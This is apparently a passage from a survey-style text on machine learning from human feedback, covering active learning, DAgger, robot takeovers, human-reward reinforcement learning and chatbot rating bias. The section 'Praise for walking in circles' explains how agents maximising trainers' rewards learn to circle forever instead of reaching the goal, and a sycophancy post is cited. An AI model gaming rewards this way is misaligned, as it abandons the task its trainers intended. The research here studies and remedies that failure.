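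Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, fix this by leaving part of the choice to chance. For each photograph, the program computes a probability p of asking about it. If it asks, it counts the answer 1/p times. Suppose p is 0.1 for the 1,000 summer photographs. The program asks about roughly 100 of them and counts each answer ten times, so the summer photographs still count as about 1,000 in the total. The program sets the probabilities itself, so it can compute these importance weights exactly.

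Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner converges on the best candidate rule for any distribution of data. With a minimum of 0.1, however, their first bound allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary learning. They give a way of choosing p that keeps the learner from needing many more labels than ordinary learning does. The learner keeps every rule whose weighted error is close to the lowest so far, and sets p according to how much those rules differ on the new example.

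In one experiment, this learner told handwritten 3s from 5s about as well as one that had all 2,000 labels, but it asked for less than a third of them. On five other data sets, a simpler version asked for 40% to 82% of the labels, and its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than that of ordinary learning to 0.8 points higher.

These savings are much smaller than those of binary search, as theory predicts when even the best candidate makes errors. If the best candidate has an error of ν and the learner must come within ε of it, there are problems on which any active learner needs a number of labels proportional to ν²/ε², while random sampling needs a number proportional to ν/ε². When the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time and the learner must get very close to it, choosing the questions therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about ten on such problems, but the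 learner can no longer halve the set of candidates with each answer.

Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived weights for the common case where the program picks from a fixed collection and never asks about the same item twice. At the start of a session with a large collection, a photograph that is ten times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about 0.1. The weights removed the bias in the estimated error, and for linear regression they also improved predictions. For neural networks that classified small images of digits and clothing, training with the weights gave results similar to or slightly worse than training without them.

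They explain this as two biases that partly cancel. A flexible neural network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training error too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, and this sampling bias makes the training error too high. Removing only the sampling bias leaves nothing to offset the first. A straight line can't overfit much, so the sampling bias is the larger of the two and correcting it helps. A single line also has to fit all the examples at once, so their weights affect the whole fit, whereas in a neural network each example mostly affects predictions for similar cases.

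Measurements of the two biases supported this account, although on the clothing images the overfitting bias was by far the larger, so the sampling bias cancelled less of it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights to test any finished model, because no further training follows that could overfit.

### A robot that asks too much

All of this assumes that a person will answer the learner's questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use paper shapes to teach the robot Simon concepts, such as a house with a pink triangle on top. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: Simon asked no questions, asked after every example, asked only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, or asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

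The learner learned more accurately and from fewer examples with each of the three kinds of questioning than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. Without questions, only six people taught their concept exactly. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone taught without questions first. Each way of teaching also used a different concept, which may have affected the results.

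People found the robot, Simon, more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions. Constant questions made teaching easiest, and one participant liked not having to think, but others felt bombarded or sidelined. Two-thirds preferred a robot that waited to be invited to ask questions over one that decided for itself when to ask. But teachers sometimes forgot to invite any, and Simon then had no advantage over a robot that couldn't ask.

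Cakmak and colleagues had worried that constant questions would make people lose track of what the robot knew, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) summarizes the experiment as showing that a constant stream of questions harms the teacher's understanding of what the robot has learned. But in the original data, people estimated Simon's accuracy better with questions than without. They overestimated it without questions, which encourages a teacher to stop too soon. With questions, they underestimated it and kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, so the sessions were no shorter.

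The teachers also left some questions unanswered. They answered a larger share when Simon asked constantly than when it asked occasionally or by invitation, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Simon could ask them to change only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before a useful one. This happened more often in the other two modes, and the teachers noticed, which probably explains the difference. If a photograph program asks about the obvious, the woman may likewise ignore its next question.

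### The person starts and the program finishes

People and programs have different strengths in choosing examples, so it makes sense to divide the work. To teach "house", a person can start with two houses that differ in all three irrelevant features. A program can't safely do this, because if it changes three features at once and the answer is "no", the answer doesn't show which change mattered. Starting from one house, it would have to test all six features separately. But it always keeps track of which features it has tested, while human teachers often forget.

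Cakmak and Thomaz therefore had ten people give two such examples and then let the learner ask questions. All ten taught the concept exactly, using close to the minimum of five examples. In their earlier experiment, where people carried out the whole strategy alone, an explanation improved their teaching but didn't make it optimal.

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, worked out what such a division guarantees. Let T be the teaching dimension (the size of the smallest sufficient set of examples) and A the number of questions an active learner needs. The person may choose up to T examples, and then the program asks questions until it is done. For some concepts, the program spends S of its A questions searching blindly for a first "yes". The worst-case numbers of labels are:

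| Who chooses | Person gives an ideal set | Person gives an example from each "yes" region | Person gives unhelpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then program | T | T + A − S | T + A |
| Program only | A | A | A |
| Person only | T | no limit | no limit |

T is never larger than A, because the answers to the program's questions form a sufficient set. Letting the person start can therefore at most double the number of labels, and it may save many. The woman's grandmother is in 2% of the photographs, so a program asking at random would need about 50 questions to find her, while the woman can probably find a picture of her in a few seconds.

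Suh and colleagues recruited 481 people online to teach a robot which car prices were acceptable. Some taught a maximum price, for which T is 2 and A is 14, and others taught a price range, for which T is 4 and A is 26. When people chose all the examples without any training, 39% of those teaching the maximum and 59% of those teaching the range stopped before they had given enough information. When people chose the first examples and the program chose the rest, everyone succeeded, with an average of 6.6 labels for the maximum and 13.1 for the range.

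Giving fewer labels did not take less time. For the price range, people answered the program's questions at 17.3 a minute but produced their own examples at 2.8 a minute. Answering 26 questions took 63 seconds, while choosing every example themselves took people 56.5 seconds.

The results also leave out everyone who gave a wrong label, because the theory assumes there are none. This removed 59 people, 46 of them from the price-range task, and left only 20 in the group that answered 26 questions. If the 12 groups were about equal, each began with about 40 people, so roughly half of this group made at least one mistake. Any such mistake could have sent a binary search to the wrong price. People only had to compare a number with one or two others, yet they mislabelled 4% of the prices the program chose and 2.2% of those they entered themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less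 attention to examples they didn't choose, and suggest showing people their past answers so that they can correct slips.

### Language models that answer the questions

A language model can answer questions without fatigue, and each answer costs very little. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the person with several small language models, trains the learner on their combined answers, and takes extra steps to limit the effect of wrong labels. It reports performance comparable to that of active learning with people.

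If answers are cheap enough, choosing which questions to ask may no longer be worthwhile. Hakimi and colleagues compared human and language-model labels for their TikTok comments. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28. Classifiers trained on the larger set did better than those trained on the human labels, even though both were scored against other human labels. This worked only when the model answered the same two questions as the crowd workers: whether a comment concerned immigrants or immigration, and then whether it was hostile.

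Active learning gave no reliable advantage over random sampling with either kind of label. This may not hold for raw data, because a language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration, which left fewer irrelevant examples for active learning to avoid. The comparison also used stored human labels, so it can't show how people would react to a stream of difficult questions.

Cheap labels can still contain systematic errors. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, marked 30.6% of the comments as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 21.8%. Qwen3.5 tended to flag comments about border control and economic competition too readily.

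Many people can judge whether a comment is hostile, but only the woman can decide whether the dog is family. A program could follow Donmez and Carbonell and divide the questions by who can answer them. A language model could pick out the photographs that show a dog, and the woman would have to say only once whether they belong in the album.

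## Corrections and rewards that react to what the learner does

The classical guarantee assumes that the distribution of the next example does not depend on the current model. Corrections violate this assumption by design. For example, the woman with the photographs labelled a dozen pictures of the neighbours' children because her program had put some of them in the family album.

A robot's actions change the situations it meets next, whereas the woman's photographs stay the same whatever the program does. Someone who trains a robot with praise and blame may also score the same action differently depending on how the robot behaved before.

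### One mistake leads to the next

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, and the learner fits a policy (a rule for picking the next action) to the recorded situations and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used this method to teach a program to steer a kart in a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off.

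Suppose the program picks the wrong steering for 1% of the images from the expert's laps. Eventually a mistake takes the kart nearer the edge than the expert ever drove. The training data contain no images from there, so the program is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the kart further out.

In the worst case, the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake. With an error rate of ε = 0.01, it then makes about 37 mistakes on average over T = 100 steps, instead of the 1 you would expect from a 1% error rate. Doubling the run from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the average number of mistakes, from about 0.5 to about 2, because a first mistake is about twice as likely and about twice as many wrong steps follow it.

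In general, the imitator's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, if the penalty for each step is at most 1. Here T²ε is 100, which is already the largest total penalty possible in 100 steps, so the bound is no help. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the penalty does grow with T², so a better proof would not remove the square.

More demonstrations do not help much either. The kart fell off as often after many laps of training data as after a few, because the expert's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner sometimes ended up right against one and got stuck.

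### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples where the learner goes:

1. The expert drives. The program records each image with the expert's steering and trains a first policy on these examples.
2. That policy drives the next lap. It drifts into places where the expert never went, and the program records the images from there.
3. The expert gives the steering he would have chosen for each of these images.
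4. The program adds the new examples to all the old ones and trains the next policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, let ε be the rate at which the final policy disagrees with the expert in the situations the policy itself produces. Over T steps, it disagrees Tε times on average, or once in the example. This count already includes any mistakes that follow from earlier ones.

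A single wrong action can still have a high cost. Let u be the most it can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner chooses the actions for the first k steps and the expert chooses the rest. Handing over one step later adds at most u times the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert's at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end adds T such terms, so the total cost of the learner's run exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

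If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is 1. If recovering from a mistake takes up to five bad steps, the bound is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is again 100. DAgger therefore protects against compounding errors only where the expert could have recovered from them.

The theorem also assumes that some policy agrees with the expert in nearly all the situations collected over the rounds. The learning algorithm must have no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one round's policy is as good as the average, so the program can keep a good one. The required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the bound includes a small constant.

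This ε is a different quantity from the 1% error on the expert's laps. It may be larger, because a policy that must handle every odd position on the track may fit the expert less well than one that handles only the racing line. But even if ε were 3%, the bound for u = 1 would be 3 mistakes, well below 37.

In the kart game, with about 1,000 images per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. An earlier method, which switched at random between policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A mistake in this task changes only a small part of the next input, so it has less chance to compound.

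Data from the learner's own runs can also be repetitive. In early rounds, Mario produced many examples of being stuck in one place. Ross and colleagues suggest this as the reason why sharing control with the expert in those rounds worked slightly better. (The average distance was 3,030 with sharing and 2,980 without.)

### When the person decides to take over

In DAgger, the expert says how they would steer while the learner is steering. This is awkward because people normally judge a turn of the wheel by how the vehicle responds. Many robot systems therefore let a person watch, take control when something goes wrong, and hand control back afterwards.

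When a person chooses when to take over from a robot, the examples depend on that person's patience as well as on the robot's behaviour. Suppose a gripper approaches a peg at a bad angle and gets stuck three seconds later, when the operator takes over. The recording shows how to back off and realign, but not what the robot should have done during the approach. If the program also treats every step without an intervention as approved, it will learn the bad approach as correct. The proof for DAgger no longer applies, because it requires the expert's action in every situation the learner visits, including those where the operator did not intervene.

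In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, as in the example of the gripper. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by how well each action would serve the task from that point. Every participant was also less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating the task from the start, which is not very surprising, because people who take over inherit an awkward position they did not create. The handover itself can also cause errors. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hand jump.

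Robots can still learn a lot from such corrections. In *Recova* (2026), fine-tuning on a mixture of the robot's own attempts and human takeovers raised the average success rate on manipulation tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of the eight episodes in the first round and in none of the seven in the fourth. Seven episodes is a small sample, and a robot that still needed help a third of the time would have about a 1 in 17 chance of completing all seven without it. The rise in success is harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections and how much from having more data.

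*AutoIntervene* (2026) compared takeovers with additional full demonstrations. Takeovers gave a higher average success rate over seven tasks and two rounds, whether a person or the software decided when to switch control. Letting the software decide worked best. It raised average success by 49.1 percentage points and used about 74% less recorded control time than the extra demonstrations. Most of the time in a full demonstration goes to steps the robot can already do.

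The number of takeovers depends on what the robot attempts, so a fall in that number is not a reliable measure of progress. *Mulligan* (2026) compared two ways of collecting data, one of which steered practice towards difficult situations. People controlled the robot for a similar share of the time under both, but the resulting policies had different success rates in separate tests.

### Praise for walking in circles

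A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to say whether a robot is doing it well. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after its actions and looks for the policy that maximizes the total reward. Designers normally write a formula for the reward, but several systems have let a person supply it instead, on the assumption that people give rewards as such a formula would.

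In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Sophie's improvement does not explain this, because 16 of the 18 sent more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot performed worst (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008). Some participants said they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped sending negative messages because they saw no effect.

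People also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of them praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. The algorithm could only treat this as approval of whatever she had just done.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) found the same preference for praise in two earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative. Eight of them were teaching programs that could barely play Tetris. Knox and Stone showed that giving mostly positive reward can stop an agent from finishing its task.

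Suppose a robot has to walk to a door five steps away. The trainer gives 1 point for each step towards the door and an extra 10 for arriving, so walking straight there earns 15 points and ends the run. The robot could instead walk round a small square, taking two steps towards the door and two away from it. The trainer gives a point for each of the first two steps, overlooks the third and takes off a point for the fourth, so each circuit earns 1 point. After 16 circuits, the robot has more points than it would have earned by walking straight to the door. With no time limit, the policy with the highest total never reaches the door.

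Many agents discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The best policy in the example depends on this factor:

| Discount factor γ | Value of walking to the door | Value of circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Knox and Stone found this pattern with real trainers. Using 19 records of people teaching a simulated car to rock its way up a hill, they fitted a model of each person's rewards and let an agent maximise the predicted total. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents earned more predicted reward when they failed than when they succeeded. In a second experiment, 42 people trained a robot on a small grid, and 35 of them gave rewards that added up to a positive total around at least one circuit.

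The simplest remedy is to set γ = 0, so that the agent picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. In the example, that action is always a step towards the door. This turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning, because the program only has to predict how the trainer would score each action. Setting γ = 0 worked best in both of these experiments. But the trainer then has to teach the right action in every situation, and if something blocks the usual route, the robot has learned nothing about the door that would help it find another route.

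*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a long-sighted alternative. The program treats the task as never ending, so reaching the door returns the robot to the start and the rewards continue. Walking to the door repeatedly now earns 15 points every five steps, or 3 points a step, while circling earns a quarter of a point a step. On the grid, agents trained this way did well at any discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, they also learned more about where the goal was, which helps when the route changes.

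This remedy still works only if the trainer gives more reward per step on the way to the goal than on any circuit. A trainer who gives one point for everything removes that difference. The grid also had only 30 squares, so the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone tried programs that mostly updated squares near the robot, as programs for larger tasks usually must, too much praise caused problems again.

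### Praise for doing better than before

Both remedies treat the trainer's scores as fixed for each situation and action, but the trainers on the grid adapted to their robots. All the trainers whose robots used a γ of 0 gave more praise than blame, while most of those whose robots used a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more blame than praise. One trainer remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

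*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds the dog crossed the green squares ("bad"), took a long way round ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared the scores people gave its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

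The same step thus earned praise as an improvement and blame otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking it now − average value under the present policy.

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the long one 5 and the best one 10. The long route has an advantage of 5 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −5 for a dog that always takes the best one. Praise for the best route should also taper off as a dog improves. If the dog takes the best route half the time and the bad one otherwise, the best route has an advantage of 5. The advantage falls to 1 when the dog takes the best route nine times in ten, and to 0 when it always does.

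The experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. The alright dog's behaviour had not changed, so the advantage of the long route is 0, but this dog got the lowest average score, although the difference from the good dog's score was not significant. People may have lost patience when the alright dog made the same detour for the third time.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner on this idea and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each piece of feedback, it changes the parameters of its policy by

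learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability).

Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Giving no feedback changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a habit without undoing it. The division stops common actions from being reinforced more just because they come up more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the average update points in the direction that most increases the agent's expected total reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

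TAMER, the short-sighted learner in Knox and Stone's work, instead treats each reward as a sample of the action's fixed score. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train it to keep a robot still whenever a ball was in view, then taught it to drive forward when only a cylinder was visible. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward for this. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimated score for staying below the score for driving. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

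This robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Using COACH, the researchers taught it five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, so the trial shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how well it would work with ordinary users.

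A click on "good" may mean that the action was better than what the robot usually does, that it was the right action, or that it had a good result. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with each of these kinds of feedback, and proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges with all three (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*). Convergence with all three is useful because the program usually cannot determine which meaning a new trainer intends.

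### Where a user marks, and what she writes there

People who correct an image also react to what the program shows them. When the biologist paints "background" on a patch that the program had outlined as a cell, she supplies both the patch's label and the fact that she chose to mark this patch rather than another. Sporring models these separately, with one probability distribution for the correct label at each place and another for where and how the user responds to a particular display.

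A label from a user stays correct when the program retrains, unless the user made a mistake or has changed her mind. But where she chose to place the label depends on the errors of the version she was looking at, as when people using Crayons painted along the edges of a hand.

An unmarked patch is much harder to interpret, as were the contacts that people skipped when building a group. Sporring notes that a user marks an error only if it is on display, she notices it, it looks wrong to her and it seems worth marking. Suppose 10% of the patches on the screen are wrong, and she looks at 80% of these errors, recognises 70% of those she looks at, and marks half of those she recognises. She then marks 28% of the errors. Of the patches she leaves unmarked, 7.4% are still wrong, compared with 10% of all patches before she started, so the lack of a mark is only weak evidence that the program was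 right.

In principle, a program could learn to predict where a user will mark and use the prediction to learn more from each correction. Sporring warns that a program could predict the user's marks well without learning any more from them. Accurate outlines on the current images don't guarantee a better model either. In one study that he reviews, five people outlined organoids (small lumps of cultured tissue) with two programs, taking about 0.7 seconds per object with each. The outlines made with Cellpose were more accurate, scoring 0.76 against 0.72 for those made with a version of Segment Anything. But on other images, the trained Cellpose model scored 0.42 and the trained Segment Anything model scored 0.51.

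It is also unclear whether correcting a model's output trains it better than labelling whole images (dense labelling). In the RootPainter comparison, correction gave a slightly higher R² than dense labelling. But if the two estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, so either method could be clearly better. Both annotators also did the correcting first, so they may have been more practised or more tired when they began dense labelling.

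Time savings are easier to demonstrate late in a project. A physician used a three-dimensional version of RootPainter to outline 933 hearts in CT scans. The last ten took 122 seconds each on average, compared with 421 seconds by hand. By then the model had learned from corrected outlines of more than 900 hearts, so this difference does not show how much time the whole project saved.

### Simulated users who click in the middle

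Trials with people are slow, so researchers usually test correction tools with simulated users. The conventional simulation finds the largest wrong area in the program's outline and clicks the point inside that area furthest from its edges. *RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) compared this simulation with 475,544 clicks by real people. Online workers saw an image, then the object to select on a grey background, then the image again, and clicked. For later clicks, the researchers showed them errors that existing programs had made.

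The conventional click was usually close to where people clicked most often, but for some objects it was far away, and for others people favoured several places. Antonov and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely people are to click on each pixel. On new images, the network's simulated clicks passed a statistical test of similarity to real clicks 55% of the time, compared with 14% for clicks drawn by a simple rule that favoured the middle of the object.

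They then counted the clicks each of several dozen outlining programs needed before its outline matched the correct one to 90% (the overlap of the two areas divided by their union). The programs needed about 5% to 29% more clicks with the fitted clicks than with conventional ones. One likely reason is that developers build and test their programs with conventional clicks. Earlier work had found that programs tend to overfit to these, and that a small shift in the click could make the outline much worse.

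Some users would need more clicks than average. Antonov and colleagues sorted possible clicks into ten groups, from least to most probable, and simulated users who always clicked within one group. Depending on the program and the images, users who made the least probable clicks needed between 3% and 79% more clicks than those who made the most probable ones.

Sporring cautions against reading these click counts as time. He cites a study by Benenson and colleagues in which rounds with four clicks took people less time than rounds with three. *RClicks* also does not test whether a program would learn more from realistic clicks, since it measures only the repair of the image on the screen.

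Antonov and colleagues had nearly half a million real clicks, but they could test the programs directly only on the first click for each object, which people make before they see any outline. Each later click responds to an error by a particular program, and another program would have made different errors. To test a new program on real corrections, researchers have to ask people to correct that program's outlines.

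## Feedback from the many users of a deployed system

The woman with the photographs is making her album only for herself, so her labels determine what belongs in it. A deployed chatbot answers millions of people who want different things, and most of them never rate an answer. Companies still train on the feedback they get, usually treating it as if it all came from a single teacher.

### From a click to a score

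A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then tunes the models in ChatGPT. The company trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

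Users' feedback comes in three forms. In a comparison, someone picks the better of two answers. A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, applies to one answer. A follow-up message ("no, I meant the 2019 election") may explain what was wrong. People can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments.

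For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two responses to a prompt have equal scores, people pick each one half the time. They pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap between responses to the same prompt, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta tuned the model behind its chatbot characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that low average scores often reflected style or the length of the conversation rather than a difficult prompt.

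The formula has two assumptions. The first is that each answer has one score that applies to every judge, so anyone who picks the lower-scoring answer does so by chance. The second is that choices are independent, so each one counts as new evidence no matter who made it. If 1,000 users make ten comparisons each, and choices by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. Nie and colleagues reduce repetition by removing near-duplicate prompts and limiting each character to 3% of the conversations.

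### Short answers for everyone

Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. In comparisons by randomly chosen users, short answers win 60% of the time, and the fitted gap between the scores of short and long answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot tuned for the highest score then gives everyone short answers, although none of the users made a mistake. More comparisons make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't change this outcome.

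The gap would be the same if every user were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 60% of the time. In that case, always answering briefly would do little harm. Distinguishing the two situations requires two comparisons per person. People with fixed tastes choose the same way both times, while nearly indifferent people do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Simple comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the 60% value a short answer one point more than a long one, because it saves them a few seconds, and the 40% value it three points less, because they needed the explanation. Long answers are then better by 0.6 points on average, even though short ones win the vote.

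*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) groups such cases under "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. The term covers differences in taste, irrational choices and comparisons that mix several objectives. One remedy is to estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which would at least show that people disagree about long answers. The chatbot could then ask the user which kind she wants.

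Developers often treat disagreement as noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each answer pair in a set drawn from user traffic. They trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the labels, or on one random label per pair. A reward model that scores answers separately matched random single labels 59.0% of the time before this training and 58.9% to 60.2% afterwards. On unanimous pairs, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71% with each of the three training sets. They conclude that single labels are too noisy for testing but good enough for training.

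Some of this noise may be differences in taste, which the experiment doesn't separate from carelessness. If 60% of users prefer the short answer and 40% don't, three random annotators are unanimous only 28% of the time, and 77% of those unanimous verdicts favour the short answer. Keeping only unanimous pairs would therefore triple the fitted gap, from 0.41 to 1.22, and make the minority look much smaller than it is. Nie and colleagues note that engagement is subjective and that their conclusion may not carry over to factual tasks.

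### People who bother to click

Ratings come from users who choose to give them, whereas comparisons come from people who were asked to judge. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages.

Whether users rate an answer depends on how good it was. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and that satisfied users rate 5% of the time and dissatisfied ones 15%. The company receives 35 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down, so the chatbot appears to satisfy 44% of users instead of 70%. With a million answers and the same rating rates, the figure would still be 44%. The woman caused a similar problem when she labelled only the crowd scenes in which she had spotted a relative.

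Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate gave 83%. (The figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.)

The counts alone can't reveal the true quality. Let q be the share of good answers, and let r₊ and r₋ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating. Then

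thumbs-up per answer = q × r₊

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × r₋.

The 35 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down give two equations for three unknowns, which are the quality and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The counts fit a quality of 70% with the response rates above, but they fit 44% equally well if everyone rates 8% of the time, or 35% if satisfied users rate slightly more often than dissatisfied ones.

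### Estimating what silent users thought

Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing information as a prior, which states how plausible different values are before the data arrive. Their method works as follows:

1. A program groups the conversations by topic and counts the answers, ratings and thumbs-up in each group.
2. Each topic has its own q, r₊ and r₋. The model assumes that the q values come from one common distribution, so a topic with few ratings gets an estimate closer to the average.
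3. The prior for r₊ is centred on 7%. The prior for the ratio r₋/r₊ is centred on 2.5, so dissatisfied users probably respond more often. Both priors are wide, and the prior on q favours no particular quality.
4. The method finds the combinations of values that fit the counts and the priors, then averages the topics' q values according to how many answers each topic has, not how many ratings.

The correction assumes that ratings are honest and that, within a topic, only the quality of the answer affects whether a user rates it. The second assumption fails if impatient people both write vaguer questions and complain more.

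To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan used 20,000 public chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as good. That made 62.5% of the answers good by GPT-4's standard, which may differ from a person's. The clustering program could not place about half of the answers in a topic, and the researchers dropped those. They then simulated the ratings. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. The estimates were:

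| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% | – |
| Topics reweighted, same response rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users | 36% | 33–40% |
| Two response rates, shared by all topics | 85% | 83–86% |
| Two response rates per topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Two response rates per topic, informed priors | 55% | 38–72% |

Only the last interval contains the true value. In 50 further simulations, that method's interval always contained the true value, and the median error was about five percentage points. The version that only reweights topics gave intervals about six points wide, which never contained the true value. Modelling more of the users' behaviour didn't help without some outside knowledge of how often they respond.

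However, the test favoured the method, because the prior for satisfied users' response rate was centred on 7%, the average in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were simulated with the same response rate, the plain average was off by only 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5, because the priors were still set for dissatisfied users to respond more.

Setting the priors for a real product is also harder than it looks. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates from a dashboard and assuming that about half of the answers are good. This makes r₊ twice the thumbs-up rate, and r₋/r₊ the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. But putting these values back into the two equations always gives a quality of 50%, whatever the rates are. They reply that the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. But even wide priors centred on these values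 pull the estimate towards 50% unless the differences between topics pull it elsewhere.

The typical interval was 40 points wide. Carefully judging 23 randomly chosen answers would give an interval of about the same width, without any assumptions about which users leave ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small labelled set like this to check the method, but a company that can collect one may get a better estimate from it than from the method.

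### Whether complaints are too noisy to use

A user's follow-up message can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't. But in these messages users also change the subject, contradict themselves and make new requests. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a model revise answers using the user's feedback and also write answers from scratch. A reward model scored the answers written from scratch higher, and Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that such feedback is a noisy learning signal.

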